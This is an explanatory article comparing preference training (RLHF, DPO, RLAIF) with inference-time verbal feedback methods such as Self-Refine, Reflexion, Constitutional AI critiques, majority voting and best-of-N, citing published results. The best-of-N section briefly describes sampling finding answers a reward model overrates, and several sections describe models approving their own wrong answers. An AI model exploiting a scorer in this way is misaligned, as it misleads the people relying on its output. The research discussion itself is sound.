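# Verbal feedback and multi-model collaboration at inference time as alternatives to preference training

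## How does feedback at inference time differ from preference training?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers that turns a prompt into an answer. Developers can improve its answers by training it further, which changes the numbers. In preference training, the standard example, they adjust the model until it gives answers that people, or an AI judge, prefer. They can instead leave the model unchanged and do more work at inference time (also called test time), when the finished model answers queries. The model may criticise its own draft and rewrite it, or several models may criticise one another, debate and combine their answers. Verbal feedback means comments on an answer, in ordinary language, that go into the prompt for the next attempt.

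In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish "model optimization", which improves the model by updating its parameters, from "inference refinement", which improves the output without changing them.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, take as their starting point:

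$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, good and bad, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. Anyone who wants a better answer can change the weights, change the prompt, or sample several answers and choose among them.

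Training changes this distribution greatly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to continue internet text. Its output starts with the right name, then drifts to the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, which has been further trained to act as an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops.

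### How preference training changes the weights

The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a simple version, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score predicting how much people would like the answer. Finally, the language model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more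 likely.

Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_w) - r_\psi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model $r_\psi$ has its own weights $\psi$. If it gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a person prefers. If one scores 3 points higher, its chance is about 95%. Training adjusts $\psi$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

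The last step then solves this problem, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\psi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ from the model. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has drifted from the old one and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

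The penalty matters because the reward model is imprecise. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices 72% of the time, or 70% for labelers whose rankings were not in the training data. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the scores are accurate, and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Despite the noisy signal, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

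Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The RLHF problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best model is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied up according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula makes $Z(x)$ cancel, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. What remains involves only the language model and the pairs. The score of an answer is now how far training has raised its probability:

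$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO then adjusts $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds $M$ comparisons, each with a prompt $x_i$, a preferred answer $y_{w,i}$ and a rejected answer $y_{l,i}$; the other symbols are as before. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both answers score zero and the loss treats them as equally good. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

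DPO is much easier to run than reinforcement learning, and open-source developers adopted it widely from late 2023. Lambert judged in 2026 that reinforcement learning nevertheless remained the better choice where performance matters most. He also describes preference training as one of several stages, after imitation of good answers and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

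The comparisons can also come from a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed a model two answers to a harmful request and a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", then asked which answer fitted the principle better. The model's choices became the preference data for harmlessness. Wolfe, in *RLAIF*, counts about 182,000 of these labels, alongside some 135,000 human labels for helpfulness. Preference training on model-generated labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It uses the same formulas, and only the origin of $\mathcal{D}$ changes.

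Replacing human labels with AI labels makes preference data much cheaper. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased, so a quirk of the judge can spread systematically through the trained model. On a narrow task, the switch can cause no visible loss of quality. Wolfe recounts an experiment on summarising Reddit posts in which people preferred the model trained with AI labels about as often as the one trained with human labels.

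### Searching for a context instead of weights

Inference-time methods start from the same distribution and pull the other lever. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, put the contrast compactly. Training searches for weights $\theta$ that make good answers more probable. Their method holds $\theta$ fixed and searches for a context $\phi$, meaning extra text in the prompt, that does the same job:

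$$\text{training: } \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \text{, change } \theta \qquad\qquad \text{inference: } \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \phi) \text{, change } \phi$$

The context $\phi$ may hold an earlier draft, a critique that points out the draft's flaws or suggests improvements, or another model's answer. Changes to $\phi$ are plain text and last only for the current query unless somebody saves them, whereas a change to the weights $\theta$ affects every later query and is unreadable because it consists of small shifts in billions of numbers.

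In one published example of feedback at inference time, a user asks for some of the best universities for studying robotics. The model samples four answers and a reward model scores them. An answer that names only MIT gets −6.5, two others get −5.2 and −3.5, and one that lists five universities gets −0.3. The model then compares the best answer with the worst and writes that the best is more comprehensive, while the worst mentions a single university in little detail. A further prompt turns this critique into suggestions, $\phi$, such as covering job placement rates and links with industry. With $\phi$ in the prompt, the model writes a new batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the cycle can repeat.

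Li and colleagues also trained a version of the same starting model with DPO. For each training prompt, they sampled five answers, used a reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring, and ran DPO on the pairs. If the robotics question had been in that set, the five-university answer would have been $y_w$ and the MIT answer $y_l$. Training on that pair, as on the pairs from every other prompt, would have nudged the weights slightly, without a written critique. The finished model would then answer a later question, whether about robotics or chemistry, in one pass.

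$\beta$ determines how far the weights should move. The exact solution above multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{6.2/\beta}$, since their scores differ by 6.2. This factor is nearly 500 at $\beta = 1$ and less than 2 at $\beta = 10$.

The two methods are less separate in practice than in formal notation, because verbal feedback can also produce training data. In the first phase of Constitutional AI, a model criticised and revised its own harmful answers, and Bai and colleagues then trained on the revisions.

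### Who gives the feedback

What a revision can achieve depends heavily on where the comments come from. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, divides automated feedback into self-feedback and feedback from outside the model, and the outside sources differ enough to list separately:

- The same model. It writes the answer, judges it and rewrites it, as in the Self-Refine method. With no outside information at any point, this is intrinsic self-correction.
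- Another model. A critic with different weights may know things or catch errors that the writer does not. Debate between different models belongs here; debate between copies of one model is closer to self-feedback.
- A reward model. It returns a bare number, but one that carries information from thousands of human or AI comparisons. The robotics example used this source and had the language model put the number into words.
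- An external check, such as a compiler, a set of tests, a search engine or a person. Reflexion, a method that keeps written reflections on failed attempts, can draw on test results in this way.

Welleck and colleagues say the distinction matters because revision can plausibly improve an answer when the feedback adds something the first attempt lacked. A compiler can show that a program is broken, which line is at fault, and what type of error occurred. A model rereading its own reasoning gets no such new information, and by 2024 prompting models to correct themselves unaided had produced mixed results.

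### Majority voting and best-of-N

There are two much simpler ways to spend extra computation, and neither needs a critique. Both draw $N$ independent answers to the same prompt.

Majority voting returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it under the name self-consistency. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many lines of reasoning, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers:

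$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$ and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with no training and no judge.

Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can win the vote even if a model gives it only 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread over ten wrong answers at 7% each, the right one wins with enough samples. But if 40% of the samples give the same tempting wrong answer, that answer wins, and more samples only make that outcome more certain. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work on the robotics question, where no two lists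 are alike.

Best-of-$N$ returns the answer that a judge or reward model scores highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}} v(x, y^{(n)})$$

where $y^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th sample and $v$ is the scoring function. On the robotics question, best-of-4 would have stopped after the first round and returned the answer with −0.3. It suits open-ended requests, and it can be strong: Welleck and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which best-of-1024 was competitive with a model trained by RLHF. It is also only as good as its scorer, and a large $N$ gives it more chances to find an answer that the scorer overrates. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting instead where a reward model is noisy or too expensive to run.

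In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain the success of methods that sample several answers by two factors: coverage, which is the chance that at least one sample is right, and how well the method selects the right one. A method can have high coverage and still select poorly. For example, a model that is right 5% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer in 40 tries. A reliable checker would find that answer, but a vote would almost always miss it unless the wrong answers rarely agreed with each other.

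These two methods are the baselines for anything more elaborate. Critique and debate also use extra model calls, so comparing them with a single answer overstates their benefit. A fair comparison allows each method the same number of tokens or samples. For example, a procedure that uses as much computation as generating ten answers has to beat a vote among ten independent answers.

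## How does a model revise an answer using its own feedback?

In the simplest form of verbal feedback, a model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it with the comments in its prompt. Three early procedures established this pattern: the critique-and-revise step of Constitutional AI (2022), Self-Refine (2023) and Reflexion (2023). They differ mainly in what information the comments draw on, which explains much of why some worked better than others.

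### The general loop

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* separates three jobs. A language model answers, a critic comments on the answer, and a refiner rewrites it. One model can do all three with a different prompt for each: $p_{\text{gen}}$ for answering, $p_{\text{fb}}$ for commenting, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for rewriting. Let $\phi_t$ be the text carried into attempt $t$, with $\phi_t$ empty for the first attempt. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $x$ is the user's request.

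1. Sample a first answer, $y_0 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, p_{\text{gen}})$, and set $t = 0$.
2. Collect a signal $s_t$ about $y_t$ from outside the model, such as a test result. In intrinsic self-correction there is none.
3. Sample feedback, $f_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_t, s_t, p_{\text{fb}})$.
4. If the stopping rule holds, or $t$ has reached a fixed limit, return $y_t$.
5. Otherwise append the answer and the feedback, $\phi_{t+1} = (\phi_t, y_t, f_t)$, sample a new answer $y_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi_{t+1}, p_{\text{ref}})$, add 1 to $t$, and return to step 2.

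Each round costs two more model calls, one for the feedback and one for the rewrite, and the prompt grows every time.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, include a short demonstration of the loop in one of their prompts. The task is to write a sensible sentence containing the words *animal*, *catch*, *horse*, *lasso* and *ride*. Lightly shortened, these are the texts that each step appends:

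| Round | Step | Text appended to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First answer | The horse catches the lasso and rides on it. |
| 1 | Feedback | Missing: animal. Sense: a horse cannot catch a lasso and ride on it. |
| 1 | Rewrite | The cowboy catches a horse with a lasso and rides on it. |
| 2 | Feedback | Missing: animal. Sense: no problem. |
| 2 | Rewrite | The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it. |
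| 3 | Feedback | Missing: none. Sense: no problem. |

Before the last rewrite, the prompt contains both earlier sentences and both sets of comments. In a live run, the loop would normally end in round 3 because the feedback in that round lists no problems.

The demonstration contains a mistake. The first two sets of comments correctly report that *animal* is missing, and neither rewrite adds the word, yet the last set reports nothing missing. The researchers, not a model, prepared this example, but this kind of mistake matters most in these methods because the loop stops and returns a faulty answer once the critic approves it. A program that searched the sentence for the five words would have caught the error.

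### Constitutional AI: a written principle guides the critique

Bai and colleagues started from a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and each round then went as follows:

1. The model answers. When a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends a (made-up) app.
2. A fixed critique request joins the end of the conversation. One version reads "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful, unethical", and continues through several other faults to "illegal". The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law.
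3. A fixed revision request follows, telling the model to rewrite the answer without any such content. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The revision takes the place of the original answer, the critique drops out, and the next round begins.

Each pair of requests expresses one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs and drew one at random for each round. Many covered harm in general, but others were narrower, such as one about suitability for young children and another about what a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The prompt also included sample critiques and revisions, because without them the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

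Every prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, with no rule for stopping early. A published sample shows the effect. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives tips. The first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", but the model still has to revise it and changes a few words. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation, and the final revision leaves the law out.

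Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. They caution that such scores become less trustworthy as they get higher. When they read the samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

Bai and colleagues also tried requesting a revision directly, without a critique. Including the critique improved harmlessness scores for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated. The improvement in large models therefore probably came mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

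The only outside input to this loop was a human-written principle. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that the first prompt didn't include an instruction to avoid harm, which made self-correction look more effective. A fairer test would include that instruction from the start and measure how much a critique improves the answer. This objection matters less for the loop's original purpose, which was to produce better answers for later training.

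### Self-Refine: answer, feedback, rewrite

Self-Refine turned the idea into a general method. Madaan and colleagues wrote a set of prompts containing worked examples for each of seven tasks. The examples in the answering prompt pair inputs with outputs. Those in the feedback prompt add comments on each output, and those in the rewriting prompt also include an improved version.

The sample comments are meant to point to particular words or lines and name a change. For a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop, the feedback is that the loop is slow brute force and that the formula $N(N+1)/2$ would be better. For a chatbot's reply, the model grades ten qualities, including relevance and fluency, out of 3, gives a reason for each grade, and adds up the grades. The rewriting prompt then includes all earlier answers and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

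Self-Refine ran for at most four rounds and, depending on the task, could stop earlier if the feedback contained a stop signal or a high enough score. For chatbot replies and acronyms, it returned the version with the highest total score rather than the last one, because revisions sometimes made things worse. For example, four successive acronyms for one title scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. On these tasks, Self-Refine therefore included a small best-of-$N$ selection with the model as its own judge.

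The comparison was with a single answer from the same model. The scores are percentages, and the last column averages the gains over the three models:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 | 32.1 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 | 28.6 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 | 26.0 |
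| Sentences with 20–30 required concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 | 20.7 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 | 16.8 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 | 6.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 | 0.1 |

Madaan and colleagues summarise these results as an average gain of about 20 points, though the mean of the 21 gains is 18.7. The average also mixes different units. For chatbot replies, sentiment and acronyms, each version's score is the share of head-to-head comparisons it won, as judged by a language model. GPT-4's gain of 49.2 points on chatbot replies means that the revised reply won 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. Human judges also preferred the revised replies, but by a smaller margin (54% to 16%, with 30% ties). For GPT-3.5, the margin was 13 points with human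 judges and 27 with the language model judge.

The initial prompts also made the first drafts worse than they needed to be. Kamoi and colleagues found that the prompt for the first chatbot reply described the desired response as "not interesting" and "not very engaging". The feedback step then scored replies lower for being dull. In the sentiment task, some examples in the initial prompt showed the wrong kind of rewriting. Some of the gain in these two tasks, which have the largest averages in the table, must therefore come from fixing problems that the initial prompts caused.

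Other experiments support the view that the comments themselves mattered. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback such as "something is wrong", and 0 when it rewrote without feedback. The differences were much smaller on making code faster, where it scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. Averaged over the models, the score for writing sentences that include required concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

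Bad feedback also explained most failures. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases from code and mathematics in which the loop did not help. The feedback suggested the wrong fix in 61% of them and misidentified where the error was in 33%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly. So the models could usually follow correct feedback but had trouble producing it.

In mathematics, the gain of 0.2 points on 1,319 questions amounts to about three questions, well within the margin of error. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, which left nothing to revise. A wrong calculation is harder to spot than a missing word or a dull reply because it can read as smoothly as a right one. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, and found that they also mostly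 confirmed their first answer when re-examining a solution.

Madaan and colleagues also ran a version that used the correct answers to decide whether the model should revise. GPT-3.5 then gained 4.8 points and ChatGPT gained 1.4. This version has an advantage because it never revises a right answer, so it cannot make one wrong. They describe the mathematics set-up as using correct labels in this way, without limiting the description to this version, so even the tiny gains in the table may be partly due to those labels.

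Extra computation alone may not explain the other gains. When Madaan and colleagues compared each Self-Refine answer with four independent ChatGPT answers, human judges still preferred the refined one to all four. This is decent evidence for open-ended writing, though four rounds of Self-Refine can use nine model calls, compared with four for the independent answers. In mathematics, where voting is possible, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found that Self-Refine did worse than a majority vote using the same number of tokens.

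The method also needed a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, could write first answers but often failed to produce feedback in the right format, and it repeated itself or went off topic when told to revise. When ChatGPT criticised and rewrote Vicuna's answers, the score on mathematics rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, still well below the 74.8% that ChatGPT scored alone.

### Reflexion: learning from a failed attempt

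Self-Refine edits a draft, but an agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as searching or moving objects, may have no draft to edit. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was built for agents. The agent tries a task and finds out whether it failed. If it did, it writes a note on what went wrong and starts again with the note in its prompt.

The procedure has three parts. An actor, the language model working on the task, produces a series of actions or an answer. An evaluator judges the attempt, often only as "success" or "failure". A reflection model, the same language model with a different prompt, reads the attempt and the verdict and writes a short explanation with a plan for next time. This text is added to a memory that the actor sees on its next try. In the notation of the general loop, $s_t$ is the verdict, and $\phi$ holds mainly the reflections. To keep the prompt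 short, the memory holds only the last one to three reflections. The memory is meant for repeated attempts at a single task, and carrying lessons over to other tasks is a further step.

In one published example from AlfWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, an agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it opens several drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands. It picks up the mug, walks to desk 2 and twice tries to use the lamp, which isn't there, and the attempt fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and continues, "In the next trial, I will go to desk 1, find the lamp". With that text in the prompt, the agent goes straight to desk 1 on its second attempt, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

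The reflection helped because the first attempt had uncovered a fact about the room. The agent had not known where the lamp was, and no amount of rereading the task would have told it. Most of Reflexion's results similarly depend on information that came from outside the model:

| Task | Model | Signal after each attempt | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-3 | Environment reports completion; a fixed rule detects when the agent is stuck | about 75% | 97% |
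| HotPotQA, with Wikipedia search | GPT-4 | Right or wrong, by comparison with the true answer | 39% | 51% |
| HotPotQA, with the relevant passages supplied | GPT-4 | Same | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | Results of running tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | GPT-4 | Same, plus compiler messages | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | Results of running tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
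| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | GPT-4 | Same | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The 22-point gain on AlfWorld came over 12 attempts. A hand-written rule triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. The baseline agent also started over whenever the rule fired, but without writing a reflection, and it stopped improving after about six attempts. Because both agents could retry, the comparison is a fairly good test of the reflections, but the 97% counts every task solved on any attempt, in an environment that can be reset freely. Shinn and colleagues found no comparable benefit on WebShop, a simulated online store, and stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

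**HotPotQA** questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shinn and colleagues report a 20-point gain in accuracy. Across three models and two set-ups on 100 questions, the gains ranged from 12 to 25 points. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one and gave the agent the result. The agent retried only the questions it had answered wrongly, so accuracy could not fall.

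Telling a model that its answer is incorrect can give it a large hint about the right one. In one sample question, the agent must choose which of two musicians, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. It picks Doherty and learns that this is wrong. On the second try it writes that both have been in seven bands, yet concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct. This feedback depends on the true answer, and a user who already had that would not need the model to try again. When *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested self-correction without correct labels, accuracy fell on every reasoning benchmark.

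The reflections contributed something beyond the hint. Retrying at random never solved a question that the baseline had failed. In another comparison, Shinn and colleagues included the full record of the last attempt in the prompt. Adding a written reflection to that record raised accuracy by a further 8 points.

On programming tasks, Reflexion's feedback comes partly from the model, which writes up to six tests from the problem description, and partly from a computer, which runs the program against them. The agent never sees the official tests, so this procedure would work in practice, unlike the one for HotPotQA. But it depends on the quality of the model's tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, programs that passed all the model's tests were wrong 1.4% of the time. On MBPP, a similar set, the figure was 16.3%, and Reflexion did worse than a single GPT-4 answer. The baseline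 was always a single attempt, so the gains on the other sets include any improvement that several attempts without feedback would have produced. On LeetCode, Reflexion doubled the score by solving six problems instead of three.

Shinn and colleagues then tested how much each part of the method contributed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 30 of them in one attempt and 34 with the full method. With tests but no written reflection, it again solved 30, because the tests exposed errors that its repairs didn't fix. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 26, because it could not identify which programs were already correct and broke some by continuing to edit them.

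A model that judges its own answers can also accept wrong ones. When Mirzaei ran Reflexion on mathematics problems without outside feedback, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) marked all its answers correct and never retried.

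## When can a model correct its own mistakes?

To correct a mistake, a model has to detect that its answer is wrong, find the faulty step and repair it. A revision loop can fail at any of these stages. The loop stops with a wrong answer if the model misses the error, and if the model flags an error where there is none, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it picks the wrong step, it rewrites something that was correct and leaves the error in place. Even when it finds the faulty step, it can't repair it without being able to do that step correctly.

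Some arithmetic shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose a model gets a share $p$ of questions right at first. The critic flags a share $r$ of the wrong answers, and revision turns a share $q$ of those into right ones. The critic also flags a share $f$ of the right answers by mistake, and revision ruins a share $b$ of those. One round then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r\,q \;-\; p\,f\,b$$

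A round of correction can lower a strong model's accuracy, because the model has few errors to fix and many right answers to ruin. For example, a critic might catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of right answers, with revision fixing 30% of the flagged errors ($q$) and ruining 30% of the flagged right answers ($b$). If the model starts at 60% accuracy, a round fixes 9.6 answers in every 100 and ruins 1.8. If it starts at 90%, a round fixes 2.4 and ruins 2.7, so accuracy falls.

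### Noticing, locating and repairing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested noticing and repair separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each model first judged its own wrong answers, then tried to correct them, once unaided and once with its own guess at the faulty step as a hint:

| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired unaided | Repaired with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
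| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

GPT-3.5 noticed 82% of its errors and repaired about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku noticed only a tenth but repaired more, probably because the repair prompt told it to check every step again, and solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model hasn't noticed an error. The 82% is less impressive than it looks because Li asked only about wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

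Li argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which resist correction, citing as evidence that DeepSeek repaired the smallest share of its errors. But the sample is small: DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30, and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the other two models' rates. Li also writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 with hints. Hints roughly halved the other two models' repair rates, as one would expect if the hints often pointed to the wrong step.

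Telling a model where its mistake is helps it correct the mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even clear-cut ones. When the researchers gave the model the mistake's true location and had it backtrack, performance rose on all five of their reasoning tasks. Part of this benefit comes from the model learning that it made a mistake, not just where.

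*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's faulty solution even when they were also given a reference solution. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) the right answer to each question they had missed and asked them to write themselves a hint that did not reveal it. Retrying with the hints raised accuracy by an average of only 4.4 points. Many hints were too general or contradicted themselves, and longer hints tended to come with smaller gains.

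Self-correction can also become riskier when it is repeated. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, picks out a faulty one and samples again from that point. Answers that the model judges correct leave the loop. The model's verdicts were right 70% to 87% of the time in every round, but it became worse at recognising the correct answers that remained. This makes sense, since the ones it could easily recognise had already left. The method still fixed more answers than it broke, but the risk of breaking a correct answer grew in later rounds.

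### The 2023 challenge

By 2023, several papers had reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged these reports in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This sets $f$ to zero in the formula above, so revision can raise accuracy but not lower it.

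Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without that signal. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and the models answered HotPotQA from memory here, without a search engine. The figures without the signal are for two rounds of revision:

| Model | Set-up | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
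| GPT-3.5 | Revised, correct answer decides when to stop | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Revised, model decides | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | Revised, correct answer decides when to stop | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | Revised, model decides | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in accuracy became a loss when the model had to decide for itself whether its answer needed correcting. The open model Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

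Two of the published transcripts show how this happens. In one, Christina invites 16 friends to a party, expects a quarter of them to stay away, and needs gift bags at $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracts the absent quarter twice and answers $18. When told to find problems with its answer, it finds this error and corrects the total to $24. In the other, Terry eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5, and the model correctly answers that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. Given the same instruction, it claims this answer is also mistaken and replaces it with a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

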